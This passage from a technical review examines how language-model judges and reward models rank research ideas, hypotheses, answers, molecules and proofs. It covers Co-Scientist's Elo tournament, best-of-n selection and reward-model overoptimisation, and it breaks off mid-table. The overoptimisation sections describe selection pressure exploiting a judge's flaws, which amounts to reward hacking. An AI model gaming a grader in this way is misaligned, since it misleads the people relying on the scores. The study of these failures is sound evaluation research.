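*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) builds a larger dataset from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. The dataset contains 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 leaderboards, with 869 pairs used for testing. The judge predicts which idea in a pair did better on a single leaderboard, rather than on several benchmarks combined.

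For each leaderboard, Mule and colleagues rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them if there was more than one measure. If s is an idea's resulting score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores on that leaderboard, the gap between ideas A and B is:

Δ = |s(A) − s(B)| / σ

They kept pairs with a gap within 0.2 of 1, 2 or 3. The table shows accuracy for a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training on the other pairs, and for GPT-5 without that training.

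| Judge | Gap about 1 | Gap about 2 | Gap about 3 | All test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 18.4% | 26.1% | 11.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.9% | 61.3% | 56.0% | 61.1% |

Contradictory verdicts count as wrong here too, and Mule and colleagues correctly put random guessing at 25%.

The trained model's lead over GPT-5 may owe a good deal to the tendency of benchmark scores to rise over time. The newer idea was better in 55% of the test pairs and worse in 21%, and in the rest both ideas dated from the same year. Always choosing the newer idea, and making a consistent guess when both were from the same year, would be right about 67% of the time, which is better than GPT-5. The descriptions contain no dates, but a model can often infer an idea's age from the techniques it uses. One version of Qwen3-8B,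 trained to explain its choices, sometimes justified them by calling an idea "more recent".

The trained model does more than prefer newer ideas, since it was right on 69.7% of the pairs in which the older idea won, compared with 84.9% when the newer one won. In a discovery loop, all candidates are new, so age can't help the model judge them. The closest match to that setting is pairs from the same year, on which its accuracy was 65.4%.

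Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar material. The trained model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5, on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. These pairs include close results, which the original test set leaves out, so the change of field does not explain the whole drop. The trained model scored 63.4% on a 1,750-pair version of Wen and colleagues' test set, and its best variant scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this favourably with untrained GPT-4.1, but Wen and colleagues' trained system had reached 77.0% on their 1,585 pairs.

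### Scoring a hypothesis by its probability

Researchers can use a language model to score a hypothesis without asking the model to evaluate it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to the model. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) scored hypotheses this way in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* They gave models the background and research question of a published paper, followed by one of 16 hypotheses, only one of which was the paper's own.

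At each position t, the model produces a number z(v), called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. If x is the token that actually comes next in the hypothesis, the model's surprise at that token is:

ℓ(t) = −log( exp z(x) / Σ exp z(v) )

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The fraction is the probability of x, so a token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.25 has a surprise of 1.39. The hypothesis's score is the average over its n tokens, and the lowest score wins:

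S = (1/n) Σ ℓ(t)

Rajwal and colleagues also tried a "raw" score, which replaces ℓ(t) with −z(x), the negative of the logit. This equals ℓ(t) − log Σ exp z(v), so it also depends on the general level of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit at a position would change the raw score without changing any probability, which makes the score harder to interpret.

The test covered seven models with 1 to 20 billion parameters and 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. For comparison, GPT-5 received all 16 hypotheses at once and had to list the five most plausible in order.

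| Method | Paper's hypothesis ranked first | Ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 16.6% | 41.7% |
| Probability score, average of seven models | 33.1% | 62.1% |
| Raw score, average of seven models | 32.8% | 59.4% |
| Raw score, Llama 3.2 1B | 53.1% | 77.4% |

On average, both scores picked the paper's hypothesis twice as often as GPT-5 did. The 53.1% in the bottom row is the best of 14 combinations of model and score, and Rajwal and colleagues warn that choosing it after seeing the results makes it too optimistic. The raw score's results varied widely between models. With Gemma 2 2B, it ranked the right hypothesis first for only 13.5% of papers. All seven models ranked the right hypothesis first on just three papers using the raw score, compared with 167 using the probability score.

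Another published figure understates GPT-5's performance. Rajwal and colleagues report that it ranked the paper's hypothesis above an alternative in only 37.4% of comparisons, less than the 50% expected from random ordering. However, GPT-5 named only five hypotheses. If the paper's hypothesis was not among them, the calculation ranked it below all 15 others, including the ten that GPT-5 had also left out. Counting those ten as ties raises the figure to about 57%, still well below the 69% to 74% that the probability score achieved with different models.

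This comparison is too narrow to show that probabilities are generally better than prompted judgments. Rajwal and colleagues prompted only one model, using a single prompt that told it to choose the most plausible hypotheses rather than the one the paper had pursued. In Earth science, GPT-5 included the paper's hypothesis in its top five only 18.5% of the time, well below the 31.3% expected by chance. Some feature of the alternatives may have systematically biased its choices toward them.

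Differences in writing may also have improved the probability score's results. Experts wrote the real hypotheses, and Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that these may be more fluent than the alternatives. A search that kept the lowest scores might end up with conventional ideas in familiar wording, since the model is likely to assign a low probability, and so a high score, to an original hypothesis.

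### Has the judge already seen the answers?

A known answer may be in a judge's training data. Tan and colleagues suspect this is why reward models scored up to 97% on the mathematics and programming parts of RewardBench, an older test. For three of the four categories in their own test, they took questions from collections designed to avoid this problem. The fourth category, 154 general-knowledge pairs, comes from an ordinary public exam collection, so a judge might have been trained on some of those answers.

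Wen and colleagues guard most thoroughly against models having already seen the outcomes. Their test pairs postdate the training data of every model they tested, and the system can retrieve only papers published before the cutoff. The unpublished ideas add a small further check.

Mule and colleagues kept ideas from appearing in both the training and test sets, but they did not split the data by date. The test set includes old ideas that may have been covered in Qwen3-8B's pretraining data, and the model's developers have not published a cutoff. Mule and colleagues argue that a model would have to memorise a huge number of comparisons, and that untrained models would do better if they had memorised the results. Neither argument is conclusive, because a model only needs to have memorised that a certain method was successful, and training may teach it to use that information. The best evidence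 comes from 52 pairs from 2025, of which one trained version of Qwen3-8B got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25, but 52 pairs are too few to show which model is better.

Rajwal and colleagues used papers from 2024 or later. Their best results came from Llama 3.2 models, whose training data ends in December 2023, while models with later cutoffs mostly did worse. If memorisation explained the results, the models with later cutoffs should have done better.

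A cutoff protects a test only temporarily. Newer models may well have read Wen and colleagues' test papers, so testing them fairly would require new pairs. *Proof of Time*, another benchmark, gives models a frozen collection of evidence and tests them on later events, such as citations and awards. New questions can be added as time passes, but citations and awards measure recognition, not correctness.

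### Close calls and open problems

Known-answer tests tend to leave out the hardest choices. JudgeBench pairs a right answer with a wrong one. Wen and colleagues remove ties, and Mule and colleagues' main test has no pairs less than 0.8 standard deviations apart. Once a search has discarded its weak candidates, most of the remaining choices are between similar ones.

In some newer tests, the judge compares complete solutions to machine-learning tasks without running them. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) collected 18,438 pairs of solutions, on which DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. A rule that always chose the more complex solution was right 50.8% of the time. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) lets the judge run small pilot experiments before choosing.

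The form of the question also matters. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2025) reported that models predicted experimental outcomes better than experts. According to Wen and colleagues, the task was to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results, and even a small trained model could get more than 80% right. *SciPredict* (2026) instead tests predictions of the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. On its 405 tasks, models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts about 20%. *SciPredict* uses several question formats, so these percentages can't be compared directly with accuracy at telling real abstracts from altered ones.

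Open problems add a difficulty that none of these tests can reproduce. Tan and colleagues found that models were about as good at judging answers as at solving the same questions. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6% of the questions and correctly judged 56.6% of the answer pairs. If this also holds for research, a judge will be least reliable on problems that no model can yet solve, which are the problems a discovery loop is meant to work on.

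Most of these tests measure choices between two candidates. *MLE-World* (2026) comes closer to a search: a model predicts the results of four candidate programs, and the one with the best prediction is kept. The chosen programs reached an average test percentile of about 17.2, compared with 10.9 for a random choice and 19.8 for running all four and keeping the one with the best validation score. The predictions achieved about 70% of the gain from running every program. But with only four candidates, the model has few chances to badly overrate one and choose it.

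## Google's Co-Scientist: one judge checked in several ways

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses about problems that nobody has solved, and Google has compared parts of it with known answers, expert preferences and laboratory experiments. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) first described it as a group of cooperating agents built on the language model Gemini 2.0. *Nature* published a later version on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026). The system gives each hypothesis two scores, a review score from a critical reading and an Elo rating from a tournament. Evidence about one score is little help in judging the other, and some of the best-known results concern neither.

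### From debates to ratings

A scientist enters a research goal in ordinary language, and the system writes and reviews hypotheses. The tournament then works as follows:

1. Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200.
2. The system pairs hypotheses for matches. It favours pairs with similar content and gives new and highly rated hypotheses more matches.
3. A prompted model reads both hypotheses and their reviews. If they are highly rated, it writes out a debate between imaginary experts over several turns and then names the better hypothesis. For lower-rated ones, it makes a single, shorter comparison.
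4. The usual Elo rule updates both ratings.

One model writes every side of the debate. Extra turns give it more chances to notice a flaw, but they don't add an independent opinion. The matches also use the reviews, so a mistake in a review can make a hypothesis lose several matches in a row.

The ratings affect later hypotheses in two ways. One agent takes the top-rated hypotheses and combines them, simplifies them or fills gaps in them from the literature. It keeps the originals, and each new version has to win its own matches, so a bad rewrite cannot replace a good hypothesis. Another agent reads the reviews and debates and summarises recurring problems and what the winners had in common. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round.

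A bias in the judge can therefore spread through written advice as well as through the scores. If the judge favours hypotheses that name a specific protein, those hypotheses will win more often, the summary may recommend naming a protein, and the next round will contain more of them. The reviewing agent reads the same advice, so its reviews are no longer independent of the tournament from the second round on. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the tournament as bringing in new knowledge while it ranks. New literature can expose a factual error but does little to correct a preference for one kind of idea.

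### Exam questions as research goals

Gottweis and colleagues used GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to test whether higher-rated answers were better. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, let it generate and rank answers, and grouped the answers into bands of 50 Elo points. Answers in higher bands were more often correct.

The bands pool answers from many tournaments, so this pattern has two possible explanations. The judge may have preferred correct answers to wrong ones on the same question. Ratings may also have spread out most on easy questions. The highest band would then contain many answers to those questions, and its accuracy would be high even if the judge had chosen badly within each question.

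The researchers therefore sampled 32 answers to each question from the baseline model, without the tournament, as a reference. The share of those answers that are correct gives an estimate of how hard the question is. If the high bands mainly contained easy questions, the baseline would do well on them too, so the gap between Co-Scientist's accuracy and the baseline's is better evidence for the ratings than the upward slope alone.

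The highest-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of questions (top-1 accuracy). Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, has 198 questions, so the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

The judge's contribution to the 78.4% depends on the answers it had to choose from. If 95% of questions had at least one correct candidate answer and a random candidate was correct 60% of the time, the judge achieved 53% of the possible gain over random choice. If a random candidate was instead correct 75% of the time, the judge achieved only 17%. The loop also rewrites the winning answers, so the 78.4% measures generation and selection together. A majority vote among the 32 baseline answers would be a useful comparison because it also picks one answer from many but needs no judge.

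GPQA answers are probably easier to judge than hypotheses. Each question has four options, and experts have already worked out which one is correct. The questions are also public, so Gemini may have seen some of them in training.

### Review scores are much weaker

The review scores did poorly on the same kind of test. Their AUC was about 0.63 on GPQA and between 0.52 and 0.60 on questions drawn from new papers, where 0.5 is chance. Newly published results are less likely to be in the training data, so the drop may mean that memorization helped on GPQA. The new questions may also have been harder.

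A weak score can still help a little if there are many candidates. Suppose half the candidates are correct and the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow normal curves of equal width. The table shows how often the top-scoring candidate would be correct.

| AUC of the score | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 53% | 54% |
| 0.60 | 63% | 71% |
| 0.63 | 67% | 77% |

At the bottom of the range for new papers, selecting from 100 candidates would be barely better than choosing at random. The results at 0.63 look respectable, but a few wrong answers with very high review scores would ruin them.

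The tournament could do better than the reviews for two reasons. It compares hypotheses side by side, and the prompted models in Bao and colleagues' survey did better at this than at scoring ideas one at a time. It also combines many verdicts. If a judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of 11 verdicts will be right 75% of the time. Verdicts from one model probably share many mistakes, though, so the real gain will be smaller.

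### Matches between highly rated ideas

Near the end of a search, the judge has to choose between two hypotheses that have each won many matches. Gottweis and colleagues examined this situation by comparing 2,000 ordinary matches with 1,800 matches between highly rated hypotheses.

Range restriction alone would lower agreement in the second group. If a score has an AUC of 0.63 over all candidates, and the scores follow the same normal curves as before, its AUC among its own top tenth is only about 0.55. A new match can do better, because the judge sees both candidates at once and may notice a difference that earlier matches did not reveal. An AUC below 0.50 would mean the judge tended to prefer the worse of two leading candidates.

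The samples are large enough to distinguish a moderate difference in AUC between the groups, about 0.035, from chance. One group has about 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong items, the other has about 900 of each, and the AUC is around 0.65. The difference would have to be larger if many matches come from the same research goal, because a judge that misunderstands a goal will get many of that goal's matches wrong. The researchers show the AUCs for these matches in a graph but do not state them in the text, so small differences between the groups are hard to assess.

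They also compared prompts. The choice of prompt matters more than usual in this system because Co-Scientist uses the long debate for highly rated hypotheses and the short comparison for the others. The same underlying model therefore judges the top hypotheses by a different procedure from the one it uses in most ordinary matches. Accuracy measured with the short prompt on ordinary pairs may not hold for the debates, and higher accuracy in the top debates could come from the prompt even if those candidates were harder to tell apart. Separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of the candidates requires running both prompts on both groups of matches.

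### Eleven expert rankings

Seven specialists provided 15 open research goals from their own fields. Co-Scientist's hypotheses received higher Elo ratings on these goals than the answers of other leading models. For 11 of the goals, experts also ranked the output of four systems: Co-Scientist, two Gemini models and OpenAI's o1. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best. The experts gave its output an average of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

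Random rankings of four systems would give each an average rank of 2.5. With only 11 rankings, a system no better than the others would average 2.36 or lower about 39% of the time. If all four systems were equally good, the one with the best average would typically score about 2.1, better than Co-Scientist did. The rankings are compatible with a real advantage but provide almost no evidence for one.

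The Elo comparison gave Co-Scientist an advantage unrelated to quality, because its hypotheses had gone through rounds of selection and rewriting to score well with a judge of this kind. The other models had answered without that judge's feedback. The experts had no part in that process, so Co-Scientist's much smaller lead in their rankings deserves more weight, even though those rankings cover only a small number of goals.

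Even if the experts had clearly preferred Co-Scientist, that would not have validated its ratings. The experts compared it with other systems, and a system can win such a comparison because its hypotheses are typically good, even if its tournament ranks them at random. To test the tournament, experts would have to compare a high-rated and a low-rated hypothesis from the same run without knowing which was which. If experts prefer the high-rated one 65% of the time, a study would need about 85 such pairs to have a good chance of detecting that preference.

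Oncologists also rated Co-Scientist's proposals for using existing drugs against cancer, but only after a pre-screening had removed some of them. The ratings cover just the proposals that passed, so we can't tell from them whether the screening removed better ones or how the oncologists would have rated a typical proposal.

### Drugs against leukaemia

The laboratory results are the most concrete evidence about Co-Scientist's output. The researchers asked it for approved drugs that might also work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Experts chose five of the candidates, and three of these (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The team then tested three candidates with no earlier evidence of working against this leukaemia, and one of them, KIRA6, was active.

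To choose these drugs, the researchers filtered candidates by review score rather than Elo rating, and by data from DepMap, a public database of the genes that different cancer cells need to grow. Experts then made the final choice. The experiments therefore tested a combination of a language model's suggestions, its reviews, a biological database and human judgment, and any of these could be responsible for a success. The review scores were the weak measure on questions with known answers, so it is risky to give them much of the credit.

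Expert screening is sensible when experiments are expensive, and Nature Asia reports that the developers intend to always keep a scientist in the loop. But screening makes the judge harder to assess. A haematologist reading a long list of candidates will recognise drugs that act on pathways known to matter in leukaemia, and might have found three active drugs out of five in a shuffled list from Co-Scientist, or in a list of approved drugs compiled without it.

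The samples are also too small to establish a success rate. With three successes in five, the true rate could be from 15% to 95%, and with one in three, from 1% to 91%. Many cancer drugs slow the growth of cells in a dish, so any success rate needs to be compared with how often plausible drugs would pass the same test without Co-Scientist's recommendation.

The team could have made that comparison by also testing low-ranked controls, drugs that Co-Scientist considered but scored poorly, in the same cells at the same doses. Four of the eight recommended drugs were active. If none of eight controls had been, a difference that large in the recommended drugs' favour would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. If half of the recommended drugs and a tenth of the low-ranked ones really work, the team would need to test about 20 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The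 controls should also go through the same expert screening, or the comparison would again mix the system's judgment with the experts'.

Another case did involve the ranking. Microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how a family of mobile genetic elements spreads between species of bacteria. They had already found, in experiments not yet published, that the elements attach themselves to the tails of different viruses. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis proposed the same mechanism. This is a known-answer test on a real research question, and the unpublished answer could not have been in the training data, although earlier papers may have contained clues. But it is only one question, and a random ranking of five hypotheses would have put the correct one first one time in five.

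### Ratings that keep rising

Gottweis and colleagues also tracked the ratings over time on 203 research goals. As Co-Scientist spent longer on a goal, its best rating and the average of its ten best ratings both rose. They present this as a sign that more computing time yields better hypotheses, but note that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

Some of the rise would happen without any improvement. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200, and in a standard Elo system the winner gains the points the loser loses, so the average stays at 1,200. The best rating can still climb as hypotheses accumulate and play more matches. Suppose all the hypotheses are equally good, the judge picks each winner at random, and a match between two equally rated hypotheses moves each rating by 16 points. After many matches, the ratings will have a standard deviation of about 54 points. The best of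 ten hypotheses will then be rated about 1,283, and the best of a hundred about 1,335.

A larger rise would show that the judge consistently prefers some hypotheses to others and, if the new leaders come from later rounds, that it prefers the rewritten versions. It would not show that the rewritten versions are better science, because the curve would look the same whether they were more accurate and more original or were longer and closer to the advice that the system distilled from earlier debates.

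The GPQA result is somewhat encouraging, but Gemini could often work out those answers, whereas the 203 goals included open problems. A direct check would be to have experts compare early and late hypotheses from the same runs without knowing when each was written. The rising curve would measure progress if experts preferred the late ones about as often as the difference in ratings predicts. If they had no preference, the system would only have become better at writing hypotheses that its judge rates highly.

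## Experiments that select candidates by a judge's score

Co-Scientist's rising ratings could not show whether its hypotheses were improving, because the same judge chose the winners and provided the only measure of their quality. Other experiments add an independent measure, such as an expert's mark. Researchers generate many candidates for each problem, have the judge pick the highest-scoring one from increasingly large sets, and grade the picks by the independent measure. If the judge is sound, the picks get better as the number of candidates grows. If selection exposes a weakness in the judge, the picks stop improving or get worse while the judge's scores for them continue to rise.

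One batch of labelled candidates provides the whole curve. Suppose a problem has N candidates, numbered from the judge's lowest score (1) to its highest (N), and candidate i has a true quality of yᵢ. In a random draw of n candidates, candidate i wins if the other n − 1 all rank below it. The average quality of the winner is therefore:

quality(n) = Σ yᵢ × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 16 candidates and draws of four, the highest-scoring candidate wins 25% of the draws and the second-highest wins 20%. When n equals N, only one draw is possible, so the curve depends on a single pick per problem at the end, where overoptimisation is most likely to appear. Every candidate also needs a label, including the losers, so experiments with human markers stay small, and those with thousands of candidates use another model as the standard.

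### Best of four with a moderately correlated judge

Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers: two from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, a level many developers would accept. But choosing the highest-scoring answer gave a recovery of only 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

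The overall correlation also rises when the judge gives higher scores to answers on prompts that every model answers well. To remove this effect, Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score from its scores and its average label from its labels. The correlation between the remainders, called the within-problem correlation, was 0.27.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation is then a weighted sum:

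overall r = r(between) × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r(within) × √(0.26 × 0.19)

Inserting 0.47 and 0.27 gives a between-prompt correlation of about 0.53. Agreement about prompts contributes 0.41 of the overall 0.47, and agreement about answers contributes only 0.06. A judge that predicted equally well which prompts get good answers, but chose between answers at random, would still have an overall correlation of 0.41.

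Landesberg repeated the test with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-problem correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is within six percentage points of the within-problem correlation for every judge. The two would be equal under joint normality, so this simple theory predicts recovery well here, provided one uses the within-problem correlation. It predicted recovery less well in a pilot that drew all four answers from one model with the same instructions, as most best-of-n systems do. The within-problem correlation there was 0.29, but recovery was 2.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with only 24 prompts.

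The choice of candidates also affects recovery. Each prompt had a fifth, deliberately bad answer, which the main analysis left out. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the four serious answers. A few very bad answers in a validation set can therefore make a judge seem good at selecting candidates when it is not.

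The reference labels are the study's main weakness. Landesberg used the scores stored with the released data without reconstructing the votes or judgments behind them. GPT-5.2 did so much better than the other judges that it would be useful to know whether a related model helped produce the labels. On 512 mathematics prompts where answers were either right or wrong, the labels are not in doubt, and recovery was still only about 30%.

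### Tied scores and pairwise judging

GPT-5 could have used 101 scores but used only about 20. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference labels tied in 16.1%. Four answers make six pairs, and in one of the six both answers come from the same model with the same instructions. The reference may have tied mostly on that pair, where a tie is reasonable. That would still leave about half of all pairs tied by the judge but not by the reference. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score 99% of the time, so the choice nearly always depended partly on chance.

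Asking the judge directly which of two answers is better avoids most ties. Landesberg tested both this method and separate scoring in best-of-2 selection on 7,000 pairs. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. When separate scores tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, direct comparison nearly always picked a winner, and 78.5% of those picks were right. The judge could evidently distinguish between answers to which it gave equal scores. Both recovery figures are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, but those pairs helped both methods.

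Comparisons lost their advantage when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers and kept the overall winner. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. Comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21.0% in the main test that the two tests probably differ in more than size. Still, a method that does better on pairs may not do better on larger sets.

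Averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking ties is not enough by itself. Repeated scoring mostly replaced random choices with ones that were little better. Direct comparison probably helped on pairs because the judge saw both answers together.

Landesberg tested a single selection from a fixed set of answers and put repeated search outside the study's scope. Four candidates are also too few to show whether the answers a judge scores highest get worse when they are chosen from many candidates.

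### Selecting from up to 60,000 candidates

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) measured the effects of much heavier selection. Human labels for so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then selected answers by the smaller judges' scores and scored the selected answers with the gold judge.

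They described the strength of selection by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from that of ordinary ones. For best-of-n selection it depends only on n (log is the natural logarithm), and the distance d is its square root:

d = √( log n − (n − 1)/n )

For n = 4, the divergence is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636, so d is 0.80. For n = 100, it is 4.605 − 0.99 = 3.615, so d is 1.90. Multiplying the number of candidates by 25 therefore little more than doubles the distance. The gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

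gain = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends downwards. Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. The coefficients depend on the judge. β was smaller for larger judges, so selection could be heavier before quality fell. Suppose, for example, that quality peaks at exactly 100 candidates.

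| Candidates | Distance d | Gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 66% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 92% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 56% |

The gain would reach zero only at about five million candidates. Overoptimisation in best-of-n selection is therefore gradual, and an experiment that stopped at 16 candidates would show only improvement.

The researchers chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the gold scores well with 60,000, although it remains an empirical description. The smaller judges' own scores rose faster with distance than α. The researchers interpret the difference as the effect of ordinary noise in the judge, which reduces the gain but cannot reverse it. They attribute most of β to answers unlike any the judge was trained on.

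Gao and his co-authors expected two judges with the same error on held-out pairs to withstand selection equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. At 1,000 candidates, they found what they call weak evidence for this. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance on ordinary pairs and also brought little improvement under selection. Agreement on ordinary pairs is therefore a useful guide when comparing judges of one family, but knowing which of two judges is better does not show where either one's curve peaks.

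The gold judge also makes the experiment cleaner than real use because its preferences are fixed and consistent, unlike those of human experts. It belongs to the same GPT-3 family as the judges it is used to check, so it may share some of their errors and miss damage that people would notice.

The paper also considers training a generator against the judge by reinforcement learning. This is closer to a discovery loop than best-of-n selection is, because each step starts from the result of the last. The gain then follows d(α − β log d). If developers retrain the judge on fresh labels at k points during training, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, assuming the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Retraining would reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from ordinary noise.

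### Limiting the strength of selection

Later work confirms that heavy selection can exploit a judge, but has changed the advice on how to select candidates. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n selection can fall short of the best possible method, and proposed a variant that penalises candidates the generator rarely produces. Sriraman and Block note that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than this variant in practice, giving either higher quality or similar quality from fewer samples. They trace the theoretical shortfall to Huang and colleagues' assumptions, but agree that a large n is still dangerous.

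Another way to limit selection is to choose with some randomness. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse soft best-of-n, which gives each of the N candidates a probability of winning that depends on its score:

P(i) = exp(γsᵢ) / Σ exp(γsⱼ)

The score s is the candidate's percentile among ordinary answers, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how strongly the method favours high scores. The choice is random at γ = 0 and approaches best-of-n as γ grows. A candidate at the top is 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one at the 90th percentile when γ = 8, and about 360,000 times as likely when γ = 128.

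With γ = 8, adding candidates eventually stops increasing selection pressure, because the winner's average percentile levels off at 87.5%, the same as for the best of seven. If the judge wildly overrates one candidate in 100, as in the earlier example, ordinary selection from 1,000 candidates would almost always pick an overrated one, whereas soft selection at γ = 8 would do so about 8% of the time. With a judge that has no such fault, however, soft selection loses much of the benefit of a large pool.

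Aminian and colleagues tested the method on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A small model, Olmo 2 1B, wrote up to 256 answers per prompt, and a language-model judge rated how harmless the selected ones were. With a strong reward model, ArmoRM 8B, ordinary selection worked without softening. With a weaker one, Beaver 7B, harmlessness fell when there were many candidates, and softening reduced the decline.

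On a scale from 0 to 1, results with the strong model ranged from about 0.5 to above 0.8, while those with the weak one all stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52. Softening prevented only a small loss, much less than the gain from using a better judge. A developer must also choose γ without knowing how bad the judge's errors are. The final ratings came from yet another model.

### Molecules optimised against one predictor

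In drug discovery, a search can build on the molecules that a learned judge scores highest. The judge is a classifier that chemists train on molecules laboratories have already tested, to predict the probability that a new molecule will act on a given protein. A search algorithm then modifies or generates molecules to raise that probability. A laboratory test would be the proper check, but testing every molecule along the way would be far too expensive.

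Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, used other classifiers as a substitute. They split the known molecules into two halves and calculated three scores:

- The optimisation score comes from a classifier trained on the first half. The search tries to raise it.
- The model control score comes from a second classifier trained on the same half with a different random seed. The search never sees it.
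- The data control score comes from a classifier trained on the second half, which the search never sees either.

All three classifiers predict the same property, so all three scores should rise if a molecule really is more likely to be active. If only the optimisation score rises, the increase comes from a quirk of one training run. If the model control score also rises but the data control score does not, the quirk is probably in the first half of the data.

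The optimisation score climbed, but both control scores ended up clearly lower and sometimes fell during the search. In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin and colleagues reproduced this pattern for three proteins (DRD2, EGFR and JAK2) with three search algorithms, running each algorithm ten times. The pattern therefore does not depend on one unusual search method.

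A gap between the scores doesn't prove that the search exploited anything. Suppose two classifiers' scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. Molecules that one classifier scores three standard deviations above the mean will average only 2.4 above it on the other. The second score still rises with the first, but more slowly. A falling control score is more serious, because imperfect correlation of this kind cannot cause it.

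Langevin and colleagues attribute failures in goal-directed generation to the classifiers rather than the search. Before any optimisation, they picked out the 5% of molecules in an external test set that the optimisation classifier scored highest. Those molecules already showed a bias in how closely they resembled the two halves of the data. *Reinterpreting Goal-Directed Generation Failures as QSAR Model Issues*, a summary of the work, argues that if classifiers disagree about high-scoring molecules from the start, a search for high scores will naturally produce disagreement.

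Under this explanation, the search algorithms are not at fault, but the validation problem is worse. Classifiers that agree well over a whole test set can still disagree about the top 5%, and this disagreement is visible without running a search. Researchers can check for it with few resources by training a second judge on different data and comparing the two on the candidates the first scores highest.

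Renz and colleagues recommended stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. This requires setting aside part of the data, which is a serious drawback when a protein has few tested molecules. The control classifiers also learned from the same kind of data as the judge, so all three could give a useless molecule a high score. Rising control scores are encouraging, but the candidates still need laboratory testing.

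### Choosing proofs by a grader's marks

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result, with human experts as the standard. OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 maths competition problems, and three experts marked the 464 proofs from 0 to 7. Two of them marked half of the proofs and settled disagreements by discussion. The judge, ProofGrader, is also based on o3. It reads each proof together with a reference solution and a marking scheme, marks it five times and takes the median.

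| Method of choosing from 16 proofs | Average expert mark |
|---|---|
| o3 labels each proof correct or incorrect | 2.48 |
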